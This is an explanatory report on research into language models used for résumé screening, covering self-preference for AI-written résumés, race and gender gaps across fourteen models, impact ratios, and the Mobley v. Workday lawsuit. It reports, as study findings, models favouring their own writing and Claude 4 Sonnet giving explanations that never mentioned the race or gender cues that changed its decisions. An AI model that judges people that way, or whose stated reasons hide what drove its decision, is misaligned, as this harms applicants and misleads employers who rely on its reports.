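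In simulated shortlists, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be selected than those with human-written résumés. Each pool contained a human-written and an AI-written version of five people's résumés, competing for four places. An employer would rarely see two versions of the same person's résumé, and real differences in experience would usually matter more than the summary. The main experiment is also artificial because the models saw only the summaries, so they had almost nothing but style to judge by.

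The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek. Taking a majority vote between each model and two very small models reduced it to between 23% and 30% for all three.

The vote may reduce bias partly by adding noise. If each of the two small models voted by coin toss, they would both back the large model's summary a quarter of the time, both oppose it a quarter of the time, and split the other half of the time, leaving the decision to the large model. That alone would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues report the reduction in bias but not whether the panel could still identify the better résumé. In Chen and Xiao's test, one of the two small models, Llama-3.2-3B, ranked candidates only slightly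 better than chance.

### Cover letters and newer models

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems with more context. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letters, the average effect of which model wrote the letter ranged from −0.53 to +0.45 points. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points. In that condition, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none.

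These effects are much smaller than those in Xu and colleagues' experiment, partly because all the letters came from AI, so the results are not evidence about applicants who write their own. The comparison suggests that style matters less when models have facts about a candidate. Much of the remaining preference came from measurable features of the letters. The models particularly favored letters that resembled the job advertisement, so copying its language may still help, as it does with a keyword filter.

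Small average effects can still push strong candidates out of the top half of a ranking. Pagan and colleagues split each job's candidates into the 25 that an evaluator rated highest on their CVs and the 25 it rated lowest, then calculated how many of the top 25 would fall out of the top half once the evaluator saw the letters. When everyone used the same writer, about 8%, or two people, fell out. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 7.3%, or 1.8 people, fell out. For some evaluators, the additional loss reached 3.2 people.

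Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and Xiao's test on the leading models of 2026, so it is still unknown whether flip rates fall as models become more capable. Their results show no clear trend, since the most valid model and one of the least valid had almost the same flip rate, but the models they tested differed little in ability. In Castleman and colleagues' experiment, the stronger models were generally better at recognising small differences in qualifications, and GPT-5 was almost unaffected by changes to the prompt.

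Evidence from outside hiring is mixed. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five recent models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded moral questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the instructions made five other models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, much less consistent in judging conversations and answers. Greater capability probably makes models less sensitive to a résumé's wording, but it has not removed order effects, which were large in some of the 2026 models that Roy and colleagues tested.

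### From comparisons to recall

None of these experiments measured recall in a realistic applicant pool. Most of them measured how often a model picks the better of two candidates, and even a high success rate can leave many qualified people below a cut-off. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows how recall then depends on how often the model scores a random qualified applicant above a random unqualified one.

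| Accuracy in pairs | Recall if 100 advance | Recall if 300 advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.98 | 81% | 98% |

With an accuracy of 0.90, a model that advances 100 people misses 44 of the 100 who are qualified. Each qualified applicant competes with 900 unqualified ones, and if even a small share of those 900 score high by chance, they fill many of the places. The validity figures above cannot be used directly in this table. In many of Castleman and colleagues' pairs, both candidates met every requirement, so they were harder to tell apart than a qualified and an unqualified applicant. A real pool also contains obviously unsuitable people who are easy to reject.

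A flip rate is an even poorer guide to recall. Suppose a model advances 60 of 100 qualified applicants when they submit plain résumés and 60 when they submit polished ones, but only 45 both times. Recall is 60% in each case, yet the outcome depends on style for 30 people. Rewording could also lower everyone's score by the same amount, which would reduce recall at a fixed cut-off without flipping the order of any two applicants.

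The cover letter experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of writing on recall, if an evaluator's own top 25 are counted as the qualified candidates. In the worst combination, the model kept about 84% of them, compared with about 92% when everyone used the same writer. But that definition assumes the model judged the CVs correctly. A more informative test would have experts label real résumés, fix a cut-off, and count how many qualified applicants pass it with each version of their résumé.

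## Whether language models treat applicants differently by race and gender

Researchers can directly test whether a language model responds to race or gender by giving it the same résumé twice under different names. Economists developed this paired-résumé method to test employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A model responds in seconds and at little cost, so researchers can now test tens of thousands of pairs.

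### What a change of name can isolate

The two copies have the same education, work history and skills, so only the name or random variation can explain a different answer. Suppose a model gives a yes or no to each copy in *N* pairs. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named copy gets a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named copy does. The gap between the two selection rates is (b − c) / N, because pairs with matching answers cancel out. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired answers, uses the same two counts:

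χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Keita and colleagues point out that a name may suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and gender, so a gap between two names may partly reflect assumptions about class.

The method also leaves out every other difference between groups, including the differences in wording that Parasurama and Sedoc found between similar men and women. Suppose a model ignores names but selects 50% of résumés that contain "executed" and 30% of those that don't. If 40% of men and 20% of women use the word, the model selects 38% of the men and 34% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.89, but a paired test would find no gap.

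In studies of real applications, differences in how language models treat racial and gender groups are hard to separate from differences in qualifications. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real résumés with people's ratings. The gaps between racial and gender groups were no larger in GPT-4's ratings than in people's, although the two sets of ratings correlated only weakly.

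### Early tests

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They added names to 554 public résumés, combining 120 first names with the surname Williams, and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job, they took the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity to the description and checked whether any group was overrepresented.

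White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so the figure for White names would be 100% even if a model favoured them only slightly in every occupation.

The result for race depended on the choice of White names. The researchers first used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and White names in only 22.2%. The first comparison is closer to a real applicant pool, but the second better separates the effect of race from the effect of how often a name appeared in the model's training data.

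In 2024, Bloomberg reporters tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having them rank candidates for several jobs. According to Wilson and Caliskan, Black women ranked first for a software engineering role in 11% of tests, and Hispanic women were twice as likely as men to rank first for a human resources role. Retail was the only occupation in which no group was at a disadvantage. If each ranking included eight equally qualified candidates, each would come first 12.5% of the time by chance, so 11% would be a small shortfall, though the gap between Black women and the most favoured group would be larger.

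Other early tests found an advantage for women. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported "reverse" gender bias in résumé scores and suggested that developers had overcorrected. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) with about 361,000 fictitious résumés and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models favoured women overall but disadvantaged Black men. A test of race alone could miss this pattern, because an advantage for Black women can cancel out a disadvantage for Black men.

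### Fourteen models over three years

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and built four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, following the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. This gave 24,024 pairs for race and 48,048 for gender. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone screen. The model assessed each candidate separately.

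In the table, a positive gap favours White or male candidates and a negative one favours Black or female candidates. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Release | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
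| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
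| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male candidates. Nine of the later models significantly favoured Black candidates, and ten of the twelve tested for gender significantly favoured women. Three of the smallest significant gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) are no longer significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of models tested.

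The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, but the older generation has only one model. The later models also show no steady trend. OpenAI's models went from favouring White candidates to slightly favouring Black candidates to almost no gap, while GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates.

Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated, which would fit a common cause. The correlation is only about 0.31 across the 13 models with figures for both gaps, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, strongly favoured women but had no clear race gap.

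GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was supposed to be the same. The researchers do not explain this difference, and it also makes some of the comparisons less reliable.

### From a gap to an impact ratio

GPT-3.5-turbo gave a yes to about 91% of all candidates. Given the gap of 2.12 points, the rates were about 92.1% for White-named candidates and 89.9% for Black-named candidates. The impact ratio is 0.899 / 0.921 = 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Yet the gap is not due to chance. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443, so χ² is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186.

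The impact ratios for all fourteen race gaps are at least 0.93. For gender, twelve of the thirteen models have ratios of at least 0.95. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception. It selected about 27.9% of women and 22.1% of men, a ratio of 0.79. Its gender gap is about three times the size of GPT-3.5-turbo's, but its ratio is so much lower mainly because it selected few people.

GPT-3.5-turbo's ratio would also fall if an employer were more selective, as in the earlier example of median scores. If its answers reflect scores with bell curves of equal width, the ratio would be about 0.8 for an employer that advanced only the top tenth and about 0.7 for one that advanced the top hundredth. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, where few applicants got callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points in callback rates meant a ratio of 0.67 (1 / 1.5).

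### Gaps that return with company context

A model that appears fair in a simple test may not appear fair in a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview candidates based on information technology résumés. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts gave little other context, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

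The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

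An employer could not have found the problem by reading the models' explanations. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

The experiment differed from real hiring because most prompts lacked a detailed job description. It also cannot show how the models would have behaved without an anti-discrimination instruction, which may have pushed them toward Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues used no such instruction and found mostly smaller gaps in the same direction, but they also used different résumés and mostly different models.

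Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found a direction *u* (a vector of length 1) along which activations for, say, White- and Black-associated text differ. They then moved each activation *v* to the midpoint *m* between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − m) u

This removes the difference along *u* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot apply it.

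### Colleges as signals

A résumé can signal race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks took the names off résumés and added membership in a college's alumni technology network. The open models they tested favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Differences in the colleges' prestige may also have affected the results, but the edit that removed race-related information from the models reduced this gap too, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

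Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, found that applicants' colleges still affected newer models' scores after the effects of names had mostly faded. They took 400 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions from 40 occupational groups, varied the names and colleges, and had twelve models score each match from 1 to 10. For LLaMA-1, an early open model, gender affected scores in about 60% of occupations and race in about 80%. These effects almost disappeared in GPT-4o and the newer Llama models. But the type of college still affected Llama 3.1's scores in about 40% of occupations, up from 20% for the previous version.

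The 40% figure includes occupations with any detectable effect, however small. On average, attending a women's college or a historically Black one instead of an Ivy League university changed Llama 3.1's scores by less than 0.04 points, although effects in different occupations may have cancelled out. The statistical method sets weak effects to zero, so a reported zero does not prove equal treatment. LLaMA-1, which showed the large effects, was barely better than chance at telling matching résumés from non-matching ones.

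### Higher pay estimates for men

A model can favour women for interviews and still suggest higher pay for men. The experiment on gendered wording described earlier was part of a larger study by Keita and colleagues. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. This time they varied the names, affiliations and self-descriptions together. Five models estimated a salary for every version in the same two roles as before, recruiter and senior HR expert.

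The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. Telling the models to base the salary on the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten. The senior role, which the prompt described as trained in fairness, did not consistently narrow the gap.

These results may be compatible with those of Gao and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini, which both teams tested, gave women more callbacks and men higher pay. But in the smaller experiment that separated names from descriptions, phrases such as "technical lead" significantly raised GPT-4o-mini's pay estimate, while a man's name, title and pronouns did not. In the models where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the pay gap.

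Race had no consistent effect on pay. When the researchers compared groups within each gender, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 in the recruiter role and none were for Llama. The researchers also checked whether models recognised the intended group. The models identified Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions almost every time but White ones only 8% of the time. In most of the misses, they answered that they could not tell.

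### Ties, forced choices and order

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how researchers ask models for a decision. Rozado (2026) describes research in which models chose women more often than equally qualified men in direct comparisons, but treated the sexes almost equally when rating résumés one at a time.

Direct comparisons can exaggerate a slight preference if the model has to pick a winner. Suppose a model scores two candidates equally but breaks ties in favour of one group 56% of the time. The selection rates are then 56% and 44%, an impact ratio of 0.79. When the model assesses candidates separately, the same preference might change the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

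*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found a large disparity between applicants of different backgrounds only when models were forced to choose between résumés. The study used 20 base résumés for jobs in Sydney and added short passages about community activities and interests to suggest one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. When nine open models had to choose between the Anglo version and another, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, but they mostly picked whichever résumé came first. The disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94% of the time. When the models scored each résumé separately, any general difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. The models could often infer an applicant's background, so faint signals do not explain the small difference.

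Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether changing the type of question could reverse a bias, as Martin Lukk (2026) had reported for decisions about charitable aid. Besides the rankings described earlier, they had their five 2026 models rate applications from 1 to 5 and give yes-or-no decisions on hiring, loans and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated Black-named candidates about 0.05 points higher, and their yes rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

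A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a real gap. To check this, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings, and they reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they collected enough extra rankings to rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a place. However, the hiring tests used only 12 base applications. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only for a borderline candidate, and few of the 12 may have been borderline.

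In rankings, the advantage of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The two estimates are too imprecise to establish that order matters more, but if an audit always listed White candidates first, the advantage of being first could be mistaken for racial bias. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models can favour the first option when all the candidates are strong and later ones when they are weaker.

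Even a careful design can produce a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions, applications with Black names seemed to lose about 0.3 points. This happened because a scheduling error had attached Black names to weaker applications. On the same applications, the rewording had almost no effect.

### Name lists, occupations and countries

Two studies of "Black names" may test quite different things. Iso and colleagues generated their names with software and used Zulu and Ghanaian names for Black applicants, which may signal a foreign background to a US employer. They also listed Lucía, Juana and Joanna as men's names and Benjamin and Rodrigo as women's, and such mistakes shrink any measured gender gap. A few names included "Dr.", which could raise an applicant's score regardless of race. Individual names may matter too, since *Fragile Preferences* found that models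 favoured certain names even after the researchers controlled for race and gender.

Some models change a résumé's score when any name is added. Webster compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores under Black, Hispanic and White names alike. Comparing only Black-named and nameless résumés could therefore suggest a bias against Black applicants, even though the model lowered scores for all three groups.

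Gaps can vary by occupation, as in Bloomberg's test, but they don't always follow stereotypes. Wilson and Caliskan found that women's names did better in a few occupations, including engineering, where women make up only 15% of US workers in the relevant category.

The groups that models favour may also depend on the country. In the Singapore study of anonymised résumés, Tan and colleagues found that models usually ranked candidates with Chinese or Caucasian markers highest and those with Indian or Malay markers lowest, both when comparing candidates directly and when scoring them separately. Since the markers were languages, hobbies and activities, some of the difference could reflect how the models valued those details themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that newer models favour minorities everywhere.

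### Corrected bias, over-correction or noise

The change since GPT-3.5 has three possible explanations. Developers may have removed most of the earlier bias, they may have overcorrected for it, or the tests themselves may produce many of the remaining gaps.

The near-zero gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and for Vohra and Ravikiran's five models support the first explanation. But several other models from 2026 had clear gaps in Gao and colleagues' test, so any correction is incomplete. The effect of adding company details suggests that it may also be fragile.

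Over-correction would explain why the gaps on US résumés so often have the same direction. All thirteen models after GPT-3.5-turbo favoured Black candidates, some only barely. If each had been equally likely to lean either way, that would happen about once in 8,000 tries. Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, but they did not test this. All the models were also given the same lists of names, so a peculiarity of the lists could have pushed the results in the same direction. Among equally qualified candidates, some of the models that Castleman and colleagues tested also favoured historically disadvantaged groups, while Roy and colleagues found no significant difference by caste in India.

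Noise cannot easily explain gaps that are consistent across thousands of pairs, but it explains many differences between individual applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) measured how the subjectivity of model-written résumé summaries changed when researchers swapped the name. For GPT-4o-mini, the average change was almost zero when the new name came from a different group. Large shifts were about equally common in both directions and only 3% to 6% more frequent than when the new name came from the same group. For one Gemma model, though, large shifts were nearly twice as frequent between Asian men's and Hispanic women's names as within groups, so noise doesn't fully explain them.

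A model with no average bias can still give many people different answers under different names. GPT-oss-120b had no clear race gap in Gao and colleagues' test, yet the White-named and Black-named candidates got different answers in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, or about one in nine. Only the White-named candidate got a yes in 1,382 of those pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 1,421. Some of these differences may be unrelated to the names, because a hosted model can give different answers to an identical request even on its most predictable setting. Submitting each résumé twice under the same name would show how often that happens.

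## How far findings carry from one vendor to another

A failure found in one vendor's tool may also occur in another's if the two tools work in a similar way. For example, a model trained on past hires may learn to penalise words that women use. The failure can be expected to be about as large only if the employers also use similar settings and cut-offs, attract similar applicants, and have recruiters who treat the output similarly. These conditions may not hold even for two customers of the same vendor.

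### Testing the conditions

Findings about keyword filters carry over most easily between vendors, because any filter that matches whole words will miss applicants who use a synonym the recruiter did not list. How many it misses depends on the recruiter's list, the cut-off and the applicants' habits, so the 52% recall in Fofanah's simulation is weak evidence of how any particular employer's filter performs.

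Machine-learning tools are harder to compare because they can learn from different kinds of data. Amazon's models learned from past candidates' résumés, and pymetrics's from current employees' game results. Amazon's experience is a good reason to check whether game measures act as proxies for gender, but it cannot show how strong the effect would be. Even the direction of a bias may not carry over. In the callback test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-named candidates, while most later models slightly favoured Black-named ones.

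Gerchick and colleagues note that employers often set different cut-offs for the same tool. Some of the New York reports they collected gave one tool's results for the same applicants at several cut-offs. In some cases the selection rates changed with the cut-off. In others they were identical, which could happen only if nobody scored between the cut-offs or the auditor made a mistake.

Applicant pools also differ. Pymetrics tested its models on a balanced group from its own database, but some of the models still had a disparate impact on the people who applied.

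The last condition concerns recruiters, since a tool's error harms an applicant only if someone acts on it. Suppose a tool recommends a share *s* of a group, and recruiters interview a share *a* of the people it recommends and a share *b* of the people it does not. Then

interview rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Take a tool that recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67, and recruiters who interview half of the recommended applicants from either group:

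| Share of non-recommended applicants interviewed (*b*) | Group A's interview rate | Group B's interview rate | Impact ratio for interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.76 |
| 25% | 40% | 35% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The same biased tool fails the four-fifths rule at one employer and passes at another. Employers differ in how much they rely on such tools. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some employers short-list applicants from the bottom half of a ranking, while the UK regulator concluded that many of the employers it spoke with were probably letting software decide. The formula also assumes that recruiters treat the two groups alike. If they don't, their own bias could widen the gap or offset it.

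### Ten models on the same applicants

Running several tools on the same applicants can show how much the tool itself matters. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general language models with Match Score, a model that the hiring software company Eightfold trained on hiring data. All four authors worked at Eightfold.

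The researchers used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés. Each language model got the same kind of prompt, which included an instruction not to judge candidates on protected attributes, and returned a score. The researchers counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, and as successful if the candidate had reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired.

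The first three columns of figures give the lowest impact ratio for any group. The models appear in order of race ratio. AUROC measures how well a model ranks successful candidates above unsuccessful ones.

| Model | Race | Gender | Race and gender combined | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.85 | 0.753 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.809 | 0.850 | 0.620 | 0.75 | 0.710 |
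| o4-mini | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.714 | 0.76 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.773 | 0.76 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.773 | 0.851 | 0.616 | 0.76 | 0.714 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.718 | 0.873 | 0.603 | 0.77 | 0.749 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.673 | 0.76 | 0.719 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.684 | 0.919 | 0.624 | 0.77 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.667 | 0.907 | 0.666 | 0.74 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini | 0.640 | 0.938 | 0.647 | 0.76 | 0.705 |

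The language models showed a similar kind of racial disparity, but its size varied much more. Eight of the nine had a race ratio below 0.8, and the ninth barely passed. The ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, although the applicants, jobs and cut-off rule were the same. The difference between two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, covered most of that range.

A low ratio here does not necessarily mean that a model favoured White applicants. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of White applicants and 65.9% of Black applicants, so the Black-to-White ratio was 0.96. The model's lowest ratio, 0.774 (95% confidence interval about 0.70 to 0.85), compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have applied for different jobs, and they do not report how often each group succeeded. Some of the gaps could therefore reflect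 differences in how well candidates suited the jobs.

This may explain why the results differ so much from those of paired tests. When Gao and colleagues changed only the name, GPT-4o-mini's race gap was less than one percentage point. An employer that looked only at that test could expect an impact ratio near 1.0 and then find a much lower one among its real applicants, whose résumés differ in many other ways.

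The comparison between Match Score and the language models is weaker evidence. Eightfold has a commercial interest in the result, and its staff chose the data, the prompt and the competing models. They trained Match Score on earlier hiring data but gave the language models no examples. More importantly, the test data came from a bias audit of Eightfold's own tool, so recruiters may have seen its scores when deciding whom to interview. In the extreme case, if recruiters interviewed exactly the people with high scores, Match Score would appear perfectly accurate even with randomly assigned scores.

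Match Score's advantage in accuracy also nearly disappears at the cut-off the researchers used, where its F1 was 0.753 and GPT-4.1's was 0.749. Its advantage on race is much larger and harder to dismiss. But this does not show that specialised models are generally fairer than language models, because the researchers tested only one specialised model, and some of pymetrics's specialised models had low ratios.

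Outside checks on these results are limited. The data came from a New York bias audit, and BABL AI, the firm that audited pymetrics, wrote the report on it. Such an audit covers selection or scoring rates, not accuracy or a comparison with language models. Match Score is proprietary, so other researchers would need Eightfold's cooperation to repeat the test.

### Different tools under one name

Findings may not carry over even within one vendor. The gap between o3-mini and o4-mini shows how much two models from one developer can differ, and a hiring product may switch models without changing its name. Readers of the New York audits often can't detect such a switch. When Gerchick and colleagues compared reports from 2023 and 2024, they found it hard to tell whether a changed impact ratio came from a new model or from new applicants, because the reports lacked version numbers. They recommend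 that every audit identify the tool's version and the date it was first used.

Training a model for each client creates a similar problem. At pymetrics, the employer influenced its model mainly by choosing which employees served as positive examples, so two banks hiring analysts could get models that rewarded different behaviour in the same games. Twelve of the games were used for every position. A flaw in one of them could affect many clients, but the effect would depend on how much weight each model gave that game. A finding transfers most directly when two companies use an identical model, as happened with 42 of pymetrics's models, though the companies' applicants may still differ.

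Gerchick and colleagues have published the data from all 116 New York audits, which cover 22 vendors. Ranking the vendors by impact ratio would mix the effect of the tool with the effects of the jobs, the applicants and the cut-offs, and most of the audits do not identify the job. A vendor whose auditor had used randomly generated scores would also rank near the top.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California depends on whether one vendor's tools count as a common practice across employers that configure them differently. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its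 AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools evaluate qualifications and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence of a common cause. Someone with a 2% chance of success at each of 100 unrelated employers would have a 13% chance of being rejected by all of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). The speed of some rejections suggests automation more strongly. Mobley received one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to PPC Land. But a knockout question written by the employer could also produce a rejection that fast.

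In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent and that its tools had a disparate impact. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had supported Mobley's argument.

The question of transfer came up in February 2025, when Mobley asked to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join a collective action on age discrimination. Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off, and that the effect of at least one feature would depend on an employer's existing workforce. Lin nevertheless approved the notice in May, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).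 She accepted that Mobley had identified a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that common evidence could show whether that system disadvantaged people over 40, even if the effect was stronger at some employers than at others. She compared the case with one against Costco, which had argued unsuccessfully that some regions showed no discrimination.

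The ruling did not find that Workday's software discriminates. At this stage the plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege that their situations were similar, and Lin left Workday free to present evidence later that its system does not work in a unified way. She also excluded applicants screened only by criteria the employer had chosen, because the software would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

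By her reasoning, a net effect across many employers may be enough to start a disparate impact case. But it would not show whether one employer's own use of the tool has that effect, just as pymetrics's overall results did not show which positions had low ratios.

The order also left open what counts as a recommendation. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature rates an applicant's skills against a job posting as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Any impact ratio would depend on whether "good" counts as selection, and the treatment of that rating may differ from one employer to another.

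In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in April 2024. HR Dive reported that Workday called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform". One of its features, Spotlight, considers job titles, location, years of experience and education, whereas Candidate Skills Match focuses mainly on skills. These inputs could matter for an age claim, because a preference for a certain number of years' experience might affect older applicants even if skill matching did not. Lin postponed considering differences between the algorithms until Workday asked her to break up the collective.

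The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Workday replied that the feature only connects employers to other companies' products, although it gave the court no evidence for this at the time. If an employer did use pymetrics through Workday, the findings about pymetrics would be relevant to that assessment, but they would not show how Candidate Skills Match treats a résumé.

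### Where the case stood in late 2026

Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join the age claim, according to a press release by the law firms Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026). More than 15,000 joined. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for their discrimination claims as well. Class members, unlike members of a collective, do not have to opt in.

Several rulings that summer had favoured the applicants. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law, reasoning that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* adds that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late. The dismissal is therefore not evidence of how the tools treat those applicants. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a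 ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

On June 1 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs therefore cannot use these tests, which may be the most informative evidence, to find out whether Workday's features behave alike.

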